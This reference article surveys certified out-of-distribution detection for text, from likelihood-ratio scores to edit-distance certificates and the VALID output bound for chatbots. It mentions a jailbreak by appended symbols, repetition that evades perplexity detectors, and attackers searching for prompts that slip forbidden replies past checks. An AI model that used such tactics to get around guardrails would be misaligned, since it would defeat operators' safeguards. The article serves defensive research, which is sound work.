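# Certified out-of-distribution detection for text under large domain shift

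## Out-of-distribution text and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the data used to build a system. For text, the system is usually a classifier or a language model, which may produce unreliable or unwanted output on material outside its purpose. A certified detector adds a mathematical guarantee about some part of the decision.

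Users of a health service's medical chatbot might ask how to file a late tax return or paste in thirty lines of *King Lear*. Neither text is related to the service, but the underlying language model can respond fluently to both because its developers trained it on a large part of the web. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) opens with a similar example, in which a health chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud until the user appends a string of odd symbols to the request.

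Text is in-distribution (ID) if it is of the kind the service handles, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other source. A detector should flag OOD text. The detector can check the user's request before the model answers, or the model's reply before the user sees it. Emde and colleagues check replies, while *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks requests, so that an operator can reject unsupported ones before paying for an answer.

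Text is out-of-distribution (OOD) here if it falls outside the domain the model is deployed for, even if the model saw similar text in training. A large language model has almost certainly seen Shakespeare, for example. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) notes that web-scale training has blurred the line between text inside and outside the training data, and *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) defines in-distribution text by the dataset of the task at hand, whatever the model saw earlier. But nobody can write down the distribution of all medical answers. Emde and colleagues define the target domain as a set of token sequences, concede that they cannot list the unwanted ones, and use finite datasets in place of both. Their medical domain is PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical questions and answers with about 200,000 pairs for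 training and 1,000 for testing. Their OOD text is SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, minus its medical categories. Any measured result therefore applies to these two datasets and can reflect accidental differences between them, such as length.

### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a single score for each text and compares it with a threshold. Some scores are higher for OOD texts and others are lower, so the detector rejects texts above or below the threshold accordingly. Uppaal and colleagues follow a common convention and set the threshold so that 95% of ID texts pass. Moving it to reject fewer ID texts lets more OOD texts through, and vice versa. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn OOD text looks more foreign by that score than a randomly drawn ID text. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation,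 and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank ID texts as more foreign than OOD texts, which happens surprisingly often.

Most scores for text belong to a few families. If the system sorts texts into classes, the simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives its top class. Low confidence counts as a sign of OOD text. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that confidence concerns which label fits, whereas a detector must determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only to distinguish cars from trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence. Their experiments are mostly on images, but the objection also applies to text because it concerns what a classifier learns from its training task.

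Another family of scores measures how far a text's hidden representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes for it at a given layer, lies from those of the ID texts. The Mahalanobis distance, (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), measures from the mean of the ID points and scales each direction by how much the ID data vary along it. Here h is the text's representation, and μ and Σ are the ID mean and covariance. A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance to the k-th closest ID text. Li, Lu and colleagues object to these scores too, because the network may never have had reason to learn the features that would separate OOD text from ID text.

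The remaining scores use the probability that a language model gives the text. The likelihood is that probability alone, and the likelihood ratio is that probability divided by the one a second model gives the same text. Emde and colleagues use the likelihood ratio to derive certificates for language model output.

### Why raw likelihood misleads

A language model works on tokens, units about the size of a word or a piece of one, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

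p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor is at most one, so a longer text nearly always has a smaller product. Suppose an operator has a general model and trains another on medical text. The numbers below are invented.

| Text | Tokens | Likelihood, medical model | Per-token average, medical model | Per-token average, general model | Ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
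| Medical answer | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Tax question | 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| Four-token phrase, five times over | 20 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.505 | 0.580 | 1.15 |

The medical model gives the tax question a raw likelihood about 10³⁹ times that of the medical answer, only because the question is shorter. Length has the same effect in real corpora. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used 20 Newsgroups, a set of long discussion-board posts, as ID text and SST-2, single sentences from film reviews, as OOD text. The raw likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, which means it was almost always higher for the OOD sentence than for the ID post.

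Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities corrects for length. Its inverse is the perplexity, the form most papers use. In the table, the medical answer now scores higher than the tax question, 0.30 to 0.05. The repeated phrase still scores highest, because once a phrase has appeared a few times, a model gives the next repetition a high probability. The table uses 0.9 for each of the sixteen repeated tokens. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found this problem when they tested sentence pairs with "and true is true" appended five times. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196 on these pairs, and the researchers warned that an attacker could use repetition to evade such a detector.

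### Dividing by a second model

The last column of the table divides the general model's average by the medical model's. Whatever makes a text easy for any language model raises both averages, so its effect largely cancels. The tax question now stands out at 4.0, compared with 0.67 for the medical answer. In the repeated phrase, the sixteen easy tokens each contribute a factor of one, so only the first four move the ratio away from 1. The ratio is correctly higher than the medical answer's, but the easy tokens have pulled it close to 1.

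The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a theoretical reason to prefer the ratio. If we knew the true distributions of ID and OOD text, their ratio would be the best possible test. The OOD distribution is unknown, so it has to be approximated. Zhang and colleagues point out that using raw likelihood amounts to assuming a uniform distribution, as if users typed random strings of tokens. A general language model is a better approximation, since most of what a chatbot receives is ordinary language. Their score is the text's probability under a pretrained model divided by its probability under the same model after fine-tuning (further training) on ID text. On the newsgroup and film-review pair, the ratio scored 1.000, compared with 0.008 for likelihood.

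A whole-text ratio still depends on length. Emde and colleagues give an example in which the general model assigns every token a probability of 0.1, while a small model trained on the domain assigns 0.05 to each ID token and 0.01 to each OOD token. The ratio is therefore 2 per ID token and 10 per OOD token, and it multiplies across tokens. Ten ID tokens give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and three OOD tokens give 10³ = 1,000, so a fixed threshold between the two would reject the ID text and accept the OOD text. Emde and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm of the ratio by the number of tokens.

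The ratio works less well when the general model is a poor proxy for the OOD text. On a collection of SMS spam, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model only on legitimate messages and got 0.866 from the ratio and 0.960 from plain likelihood. They attribute the gap to spammers' deliberate misspellings, which make spam unlike ordinary language.

Detection is harder when the text is a short request to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also tested MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, with mathematics problems as ID text and everyday yes/no questions as OOD text. The ratio scored 0.130 on the question alone and 0.751 on the model's answer given the question. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath computed the percentage of states that have one, and a reply like that contains more evidence for a detector to use than the question does.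 Scoring the answer given the question did not work for every model. For a model fine-tuned on law and tested against SQuAD, it scored only 0.392, while the answer alone scored 0.908.

### Background shift and semantic shift

Which score works also depends on how the out-of-distribution text differs from the training text. In 2021, Arora and colleagues split a text's features into semantic features, which help predict the label, and background features, which have the same distribution whatever the label. For a classifier of positive and negative reviews, "beautifully" is semantic, while "movie" or "book" is background. A move from film reviews to book reviews is therefore a background shift. A flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers faces a semantic shift, because the request belongs to a class that was not in its training data.

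By Bayes' rule, a classifier's probability for a label is proportional to how well the text fits that label. Background features fit every label equally well, so they cancel out, and background shift should not affect the classifier's confidence. A language model's likelihood depends on every token, so both kinds of shift should affect it.

Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of English datasets, twelve with mainly background shift and two with semantic shift. They compared the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier (110 million parameters) with the perplexity of a GPT-2 language model of similar size, each fine-tuned on the ID data. Perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background pairs, often by a wide margin. It scored 0.987 against 0.575 for confidence when the ID texts were film-review sentences and the OOD texts were Yelp reviews of businesses. The exception was a pair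 of inference datasets, MNLI and RTE. Confidence did better on both semantic pairs, scoring 0.789 against 0.602 on news categories and 0.888 against 0.754 on encyclopedia topics.

The background result looks reliable, but the semantic result is based on two pairs. On the encyclopedia pair, the order reverses if we measure the share of ID texts wrongly rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts.

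These terms also depend on a classification task. A medical chatbot has no labels, so people use the terms more loosely there. Background shift then means a change of style or source, and semantic shift means a change of subject or meaning. The rest of this reference uses the looser definitions.

### What newer detectors changed

The 2021 comparison used small models, and part of it is out of date. Likelihood is no longer weak on semantic shift when it is used as a ratio between two models far larger than GPT-2. On SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands where the OOD texts are types of command missing from the ID data, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.993 for the ratio with a 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier group had found the same ratio inferior with GPT-2, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. Semantic shift is still harder to detect on CLINC150, which has 150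 narrow types of request. The ratio reached 0.917 there, and a distance method with access to the class labels reached 0.982.

Distance scores show the older pattern more sharply. Uppaal and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to RoBERTa without fine-tuning. It separated newsgroup posts from film-review sentences perfectly, and scored 0.996 at separating film reviews from shorter film-review sentences. On unseen categories within one news corpus it scored only 0.550, barely better than chance. The pattern also held on Llama 2, where Li, Wang and colleagues measured 0.999 for the Mahalanobis distance against a distant corpus and 0.671 between supported and unsupported questions to the same bank. Results on larger models could have differed, because Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, found that LLaMA models spread their representations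 fairly evenly over all directions, unlike the smaller BERT family, which includes RoBERTa.

No score is best on every corpus. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares detectors on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using its training corpus, the Pile, as ID text. Perplexity averages 0.776 over five OOD corpora, ahead of the Mahalanobis distance at 0.678, but it ranges from 0.483 on a corpus of reports to 0.992 on Twitter posts, so a detector's average over benchmarks poorly predicts its performance on any particular corpus.

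Differences in text length may explain most of the separation between ID and OOD texts in some published results. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several scores on user inputs and then compared only ID and OOD texts of similar length. One score fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam. A distance score on hate speech was still backwards after matching, at 0.444, although a classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.644. The centre of the hateful texts was farther from the reference, but the texts lay closer together, so many of them were individually nearer to the reference than ordinary texts were. The matching kept only texts from lengths that both groups shared, about 30% of the spam set for that distance score, so the matched figures describe a narrower population. Even so, testing a detector on long ID texts and short OOD ones provides little evidence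 that it can detect OOD text unless the test controls for length.

### Large domain shift

A large domain shift combines both shifts in a change of corpus that alters subject, vocabulary and style. The nearest standard term is far OOD, which Zhang and colleagues and Shaheen and Mendelson use for text that differs in both meaning and domain. Near-OOD text differs only in meaning. Both groups treat far OOD as easier to detect. The ratio's 1.000 on newsgroup posts against film-review sentences is a far-OOD result, and its 0.917 on CLINC150 is a near-OOD result.

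This distinction separates the two texts sent to the medical chatbot. The passage from *King Lear* differs from medical answers in almost every feature a score could detect. The tax question is modern, polite and about as long as a question about blood pressure, so it differs in little except its subject. A detector that catches every line of Shakespeare may still miss it. Emde and colleagues include the same contrast in one of their tests, where Shakespeare's plays are the target domain. The OOD texts include film reviews and an old Bible, which they added because its language is close to Shakespeare's.

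## What a certificate can promise about a text

Researchers call a system certified when they have proved a bound on some quantity. For text, there are at least three such quantities: the probability that a language model returns a particular reply, how far a detector's score can move when someone changes its input slightly, and the share of in-distribution texts that a detector rejects by mistake. A bound on one implies nothing about the other two, so an operator who buys a "certified" detector needs to know which quantity the proof covers.

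### Three kinds of guarantee

An output bound covers every prompt. The operator fixes the whole system and one reply y, and the proof supplies a number ε(y) such that

P(system returns y | prompt x) ≤ ε(y) for every prompt x

Emde and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any prompt, including one that an attacker has spent weeks refining. The bound applies to VALID, a method that checks each reply with a second model that never sees the prompt. The proof assumes only that the deployed system follows the stated procedure. Because VALID checks only replies, it doesn't limit what users can ask.

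A local bound covers every small change to one input. The operator fixes the detector, one text z and a distance r, and the proof supplies a number B such that

s(z′) ≤ B for every z′ within distance r of z

Here s is a score that is higher for text that looks in-distribution. If B is below the detector's acceptance threshold, no change to z within distance r can get it accepted. The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within that distance. It can apply to a request or a reply, although requests are the obvious case because the attacker writes them.

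A false positive limit covers an average. The operator fixes a score and a target rate α, such as 5%, and then sets the threshold from held-out ID texts by conformal calibration. The guarantee is

P(detector rejects a new ID text) ≤ α

where the new text and the calibration texts are both random. It assumes exchangeability, which means that new and calibration texts could swap places without changing their joint distribution. One unlucky calibration set can still produce a detector that rejects 7% of medical questions, because the limit holds on average over all such sets. The method works for requests and for replies.

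None of these guarantees proves that a text is out-of-distribution (OOD). An output bound is as easy to compute for a medical reply as for a tax reply, so a person still has to decide which replies are unwanted. A local bound starts from a text that someone has already labelled, and the false positive limit involves no OOD text.

### Why true positives need an assumption

A guarantee on the true positive rate (TPR), the share of OOD texts that a detector catches, would be more useful to most operators, but ID data alone cannot provide one. For any detector that rejects some ID texts and accepts others, we can construct a source that draws texts from the ID distribution and discards those the detector would reject. This source is OOD because it never produces the rejected texts, but the detector accepts everything it does produce, so the TPR is zero. Therefore, no lower bound above zero can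 hold for every possible OOD source.

This source consists of ordinary medical answers, which nobody wants a detector to flag. We could therefore require OOD sources to produce only texts that never occur in the ID distribution. The detector would still fail on any source that repeats a single non-medical text the detector accepts. To prevent this, it would have to reject every text outside the exact set of possible medical answers, which nobody can list. A detector that accepted only the answers in its training data would reject nearly every new medical answer.

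A false positive rate depends only on the ID distribution, so ID samples are enough to bound it. A true positive rate also depends on the OOD source, so bounding it requires information about that source, such as a sample. If a detector catches all of 1,000 passages drawn independently at random from Shakespeare's plays, its true positive rate on such passages is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to text from other sources, such as tax questions.

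In learning theory, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an algorithm can learn to detect OOD data when the test data may contain classes missing from training. It uses the "probably approximately correct" framework, in which an algorithm must, with high probability, come close to the lowest achievable error when given enough examples. A later paper on the same theory, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), proves that no such algorithm exists in several settings, and gives conditions under which one does. For fully connected networks, and ID and OOD data that never overlap, the condition is that the set of possible inputs is finite. Texts up to a fixed length form a finite set, but with 50,000 tokens and 100 positions it has about 10⁴⁷⁰ members, so its finiteness helps little in collecting training data.

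Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results very pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where roughly speaking one sample size must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the size can vary between cases. Several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which is the weaker requirement. But if the required sample size depends on an unknown source, an operator cannot tell when they have collected enough data, so the positive results do not give them a certificate.

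### Local bounds for images

Researchers developed local bounds for OOD detection on image classifiers, using the classifier's confidence as the score. An attacker adjusts the pixels of an OOD image until the classifier becomes confident about it. Testing a detector against known attacks shows only that those attacks fail. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retested earlier defences with stronger attacks and larger pixel changes, and almost all of them did worse than random guessing.

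*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) proves an upper bound on a classifier's confidence that holds for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount δ. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper uses δ = 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change that people can hardly see. The training method is called GOOD.

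The bound comes from interval bound propagation. Each pixel gets an interval from x − δ to x + δ, and the method carries these intervals through the network one layer at a time. For a layer with weights W and bias b, the new upper end is

upper′ = a(W₊ · upper + W₋ · lower + b)

where W₊ contains the positive weights, W₋ the negative ones, and a is the layer's activation function, which never decreases. The new lower end uses the same formula with upper and lower swapped. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and inputs 0.50 and 0.30, so that it normally outputs 0.70. If each input can move by 0.01, the highest possible output is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and the lowest is 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67.

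These intervals are always valid but can be too wide, because the method ignores relations between units. If two units always have the same value, their difference is zero, but with intervals of ±0.01 for each unit, the method computes a range of −0.02 to 0.02 for the difference. The excess width grows with depth, so the method works best on shallow networks.

At the last layer, Bitterwolf and colleagues convert the intervals into a bound on the confidence, and during training they minimise that bound on a large set of other images. Their example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten classes. A detector trained on outliers without certification had low confidence on the original photograph but became overconfident once an attacker adjusted the pixels. GOOD guarantees a confidence below 22.7% for every image in the neighbourhood. The lowest possible value with ten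 classes is 10%.

Shallow networks classify less accurately, however. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of this cost with a method called ProoD, which moves the proof to a separate small network. This discriminator estimates the probability d(x) that an image is in-distribution. With K classes, the combined system gives class y the probability

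p(y|x) = c(y|x) × d(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

where c is an ordinary classifier of any depth. Since c is at most one, the confidence cannot exceed d(x) × (K − 1)/K + 1/K. If the certified maximum of d over the neighbourhood is 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence stays below 0.28 whatever the classifier does. On CIFAR-10, ProoD classified 94.99% of images correctly, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network and 87.39% for a retrained GOOD model.

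*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) puts a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and calls the result DISTRO. It also compares the methods at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Image papers usually treat ID as the positive class, so their "false positive rate" is the share of OOD images accepted. The table gives this rate converted to the TPR and averaged over several OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The attacks and guarantees allow pixel changes of up to 0.01.

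| Method | Classifier accuracy | Guaranteed AUROC | TPR, no attack | TPR, under attack | TPR, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier training, no certificate | 95.5% | 0 | 95% | 30% | 0% |
| GOOD | 90.1% | 0.575 | 70% | 52% | 28% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 0.596 | 95% | 14% | 0% |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 0.595 | 95% | 65% | 0% |

The guaranteed AUROC is the lowest value that the proof allows if an attacker alters every OOD image. ProoD guarantees 0.596, but at this threshold its proof does not rule out an attacker getting every OOD image accepted. In 2021 Meinke and colleagues wrote that no existing method could give a useful bound at a fixed threshold. GOOD's 28% qualifies that claim, although GOOD also catches far fewer OOD images without an attack.

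DISTRO gives a second bound, from randomized smoothing, which works for a network of any depth. Smoothing replaces the classifier with its average prediction over many noisy copies of the image, 10,000 in the paper's experiments. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the average prediction can change by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance between images. The bound holds for the averaged classifier, not the original, and only with high probability because it relies on sampling.

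With this bound, Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 0.890 for DISTRO and 0.524 for ProoD. These figures are weaker evidence than those in the table. The theorem covers only images whose averaged confidence exceeds one half, and Franco and colleagues gave all other images a score of zero, so an OOD image with no certificate counts as an easy detection. Once the averaged confidence passes about 0.66, the theorem's formula also gives a bound above 1, which excludes nothing.

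### From pixels to word edits

Words are discrete, so text has no direct counterpart to a slightly brighter pixel. A researcher can shift the vector that a model uses for a word, but the new vector usually corresponds to no word. Even a one-word edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, such as deleting "not" from "do not take with alcohol".

One way to measure the distance between two texts is edit distance, the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies text classifiers against any combination of up to r such edits. Earlier certificates often covered only substitutions, so an attacker could get around them by inserting a single word.

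CERT-ED is also a form of randomized smoothing, with deletion as the noise. It makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word with a fixed probability p, such as 90%, and lets a classifier vote on what is left of each copy. Suppose an attacker substitutes r words. With probability pʳ, a copy has lost all of those words, and then the edit makes no difference to the vote. Each class's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. The leading class stays ahead if its lead is at least twice that amount, which gives

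r = ⌊log_p (1 − lead/2)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The same radius also covers insertions and deletions. With p = 0.9, a class that wins 95% of the vote against 5% has a lead of 0.90, and the certified radius is five words.

The lead can never exceed 1, so the formula has a maximum value that applies to every classifier. The last column of the table gives that maximum for each deletion rate. The other figures are from Huang and colleagues, who sampled 4,000 copies per certificate at a 95% confidence level.

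| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy, ordinary → certified | Median radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% → 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% → 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% → 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% → 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

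On spam and LUN, the typical text already reaches the maximum radius, so a better classifier would barely increase the median. A higher deletion rate would raise the maximum but leave the classifier less text to work with. Film reviews have a small radius and the largest loss of accuracy, probably because a few words can decide whether a review is positive.

None of the five datasets tests OOD detection. But the construction needs only a classifier that can vote on shortened texts, so it would work just as well with one that separates medical requests from all others. A radius of six on the tax question would then mean that the detector still flags it after any six word edits. That guarantee would not cover the string of odd symbols from the health chatbot example if the string were ten words long. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make more edits than a certificate allows.

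### Certifying a region inside the classifier

Guardrail classifiers screen requests or replies for harmful content, and operators usually test them by trying to get harmful text past them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) look for a formal guarantee instead. They consider defining a practical and meaningful neighbourhood of a text an unsolved problem, so they define their regions in the space of the classifier's last hidden state, the vector h from which it computes its final score, sigmoid(w · h + b).

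They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting vectors, rotating its axes to fit them closely. The lowest score in the box occurs at the corner that has the low end of every coordinate with a positive weight and the high end of every coordinate with a negative weight. This is the interval method, which is exact for a single layer. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

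The researchers trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and every box failed. The single boxes were bound to fail because some of the toxic texts used to draw them had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The boxes therefore contained points the classifier already got wrong, and running the classifier on those texts would have revealed the same fault. The boxes also fit new text poorly in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where a box drawn around 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

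A looser version fits Gaussian clusters to the vectors and computes how much of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its result to 100%, but its published precision and recall imply that it then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts, up from 6. These percentages describe the fitted clusters, which may differ from the toxic texts people actually write.

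The proof covers only the final layer, and Kezins and colleagues note that a kind of harm missing from the sample receives no certificate. An operator who adapted the method to OOD detection would have the same problem. A region built from tax questions would give no guarantee for *King Lear*, whose hidden vectors could lie anywhere.

### Counting the edits to another corpus

Edit-distance certificates cannot cover a shift to another corpus either, because the texts differ by too many edits. A 240-word medical answer and a 240-word passage from *King Lear* might, at a generous estimate, have 60 words that match in the same order, mostly words like "the" and "of". The other 180 positions in the medical answer each need at least one edit. CERT-ED's highest median radius is 8, and the largest radius it can certify at a deletion rate of 95% is 13. To raise that limit to 180, it would have to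 delete about 99.6% of the words, leaving less than one word per copy on average.

The number of texts a certificate covers can make its reach seem larger than it is. The median certificate for SatNews covers at least 10⁵⁴ texts, but there are about 10¹⁸¹⁰ possible texts of 385 words, given the vocabulary of about 50,000 words that Huang and colleagues assume.

A much larger radius would not help, because the certificate proves that the detector gives the same label to every text within the radius. If the radius around an accepted medical answer reached the passage from *King Lear*, the detector would have to accept the passage too. The radius around a correctly flagged passage has to end before any medical answer that the detector accepts, and it normally ends long before the next passage of the play. The detector therefore has to score each new passage separately. If it wrongly accepts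 one, a certified radius of six proves only that it also accepts every version within six edits.

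## Bounding what a model can output for any prompt

An output bound covers every prompt, whereas an edit-distance certificate covers only those that differ from one request by a few words. Emde and colleagues call their output bound "domain certification" and achieve it with a method named VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal).

### The target domain and the forbidden set

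Emde and colleagues divide all possible token sequences into three sets. The target domain contains the replies an operator wants, such as answers to health questions. The forbidden set, F, contains the OOD replies that pose some risk. The remaining sequences are OOD but harmless, and many are meaningless strings of tokens. The certificate does not cover them.

To decide whether a reply belongs in F, Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want it and whether it could harm the user, the operator or anyone else. A medical chatbot that repeats "The sky is blue" three times is off topic, but this neither helps nor harms anyone, so the operator can leave the reply out of F. Instructions for tax fraud clearly belong in F. Love poems are harmless, but people ask language models for poems so often that an operator might include them in F to save computing costs. The same would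 apply to reciting *King Lear*.

### Atomic and domain certificates

An atomic certificate is an output bound ε(y) for a single reply y. Every system has the trivial certificate ε(y) = 1. Emde and colleagues know of no tighter certificate for an ordinary language model, and a user can often get such a model to produce a text by asking it to repeat that text. A useful certificate is small for replies in F and large for replies in the target domain, where a small bound would stop the system from giving good answers.

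A domain certificate is a single number ε that covers the whole forbidden set:

P(system returns y | prompt x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F

The smallest valid ε is therefore the largest atomic certificate in F. In practice, Emde and colleagues compute the maximum over a finite dataset of OOD replies.

### How VALID works

VALID uses two language models. The general model, L, writes the replies. In the medical experiments it is Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The guide model, G, is much smaller and learns only from ID text. It never sees the prompt, so G(y) is the probability it gives to the reply on its own. The operator also chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of attempts T. For each prompt x, VALID follows these steps:

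1. Draw a reply y at random from L's distribution for the prompt, and count its tokens, N.
2. Compute log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)].
3. If the result is at most kN, return y.
4. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1. After T discarded replies, return "Abstained".

The score is a likelihood ratio like the ones used for detection, except that only L is conditioned on the prompt. The threshold k is in bits per token. With k = 2, VALID accepts a reply if the ratio of L's token probability to G's has a geometric mean of at most 2² = 4 over the reply.

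The extra computation is up to T replies per request, plus one run of G for each reply. Emde and colleagues consider the computation for G limited because their guides are orders of magnitude smaller than L. They add that an operator would not simply deploy the guide, even though its replies would rarely leave the domain, because such a small model is much worse at the task.

### Why the prompt drops out

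Let M be the complete system, including the check. The theorem gives an atomic certificate for every reply y of N tokens:

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y) for every prompt x

To prove the bound, suppose first that T = 1, and fix any reply y and any prompt x. L(y|x) and G(y) are then fixed numbers, so y either always passes the check for this prompt or always fails it.

If y fails, the system never returns it. Its probability is zero, and the bound holds because G(y) cannot be negative.

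If y passes the check, the system returns it whenever L draws it, so M(y|x) = L(y|x). Passing means that log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, which rearranges to L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), so the bound holds in this case too.

With more attempts, the system returns y on attempt t only if it has discarded every earlier reply and L then draws y. The probability of discarding the earlier replies is at most one, so each attempt adds at most 2^(kN) × G(y) to the probability of returning y, and T attempts add at most T times that amount.

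The prompt affects L(y|x), and therefore whether y passes the check, but it does not appear in the bound because G does not take it as input and the operator fixes k and T in advance. With one attempt, an attacker can raise the probability of getting y by making L more likely to generate it, but only until L(y|x) reaches 2^(kN) × G(y). Above that threshold, y fails the check and the probability of getting it is zero.

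Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the reply "The cow drinks milk". If VALID rejects it when a user asks what a cow drinks, it will also reject it when a user tells the model to repeat the sentence, because L is then even more likely to write it. The reply might pass if the user asks which animal drinks milk, since L would seldom answer with that exact sentence. So after a rejection, the attacker has to look for a prompt that makes L less likely to give the unwanted reply.

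The factor T is usually pessimistic. If VALID rejects a share φ of L's replies to a prompt, the exact probability of a reply that passes is

M(y|x) = L(y|x) × (1 − φᵀ) / (1 − φ)

With φ = 0.5 and T = 5, the multiplier is 1.94, and the system abstains on about 3% of requests. The bound has to use T because an attacker could choose a prompt for which φ is close to 1, and the multiplier then approaches T.

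The bound does not depend on L, so an operator could replace Llama 3 with a newer model and keep every certificate, although VALID might then reject more or fewer medical answers. The proof does require L(y|x) to be the actual probability that the system draws y. Operators often lower a model's "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely, and the check must then use the altered probabilities. VALID also needs a general model whose replies vary. If the model always gives its single most likely reply, L(y|x) = 1, and the reply passes only if 2^(kN) × G(y) is at least 1. The bound on every reply that users can receive is then at least 1, which excludes nothing.

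### A ten-token example

Emde and colleagues use invented token probabilities to illustrate the effect of length, and the same numbers can illustrate how the certificate works. L gives every token 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to each ID token and 0.01 to each OOD token. Suppose an ID reply and an OOD reply each have ten tokens, and the operator sets k = 2 and T = 1.

| | ID reply | OOD reply |
|---|---|---|
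| L(y\|x) | 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
| G(y) | 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³ | 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ |
| log₂ of the ratio | 10 | 33.2 |
| Limit kN | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | accept | reject |
| Certified bound | 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷ | 0.04¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |

The general model L gives both replies the same probability, so only the guide distinguishes them. The bound on the ID reply is about 1,000 times higher than its probability under L, so the certificate still allows that answer. The bound on the OOD reply is about 10,000 times lower than its probability under L.

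For this prompt, the system never returns the OOD reply. The bound of 10⁻¹⁴ covers the other prompts an attacker might try. A prompt that lowers L's probability to 0.03 per token would get the reply past the check, but L would generate it with probability only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The attacker does best at 0.04 per token, where the reply barely passes the check and its probability equals the bound.

The limit, kN, scales with reply length because the ratio grows by 1 bit per token for the ID reply and 3.3 bits per token for the OOD reply. Setting k to 2 bits per token separates the two kinds of reply at every length.

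Short replies still get weak certificates. If g is the geometric mean of the probabilities G gives to a reply's tokens, the bound is (2ᵏ × g)ᴺ × T. For the OOD reply, 2ᵏ × g is 0.04, so the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁵ at three tokens and 10⁻⁴² at thirty. If g were above 0.25, the bound would exceed 1 at any length.

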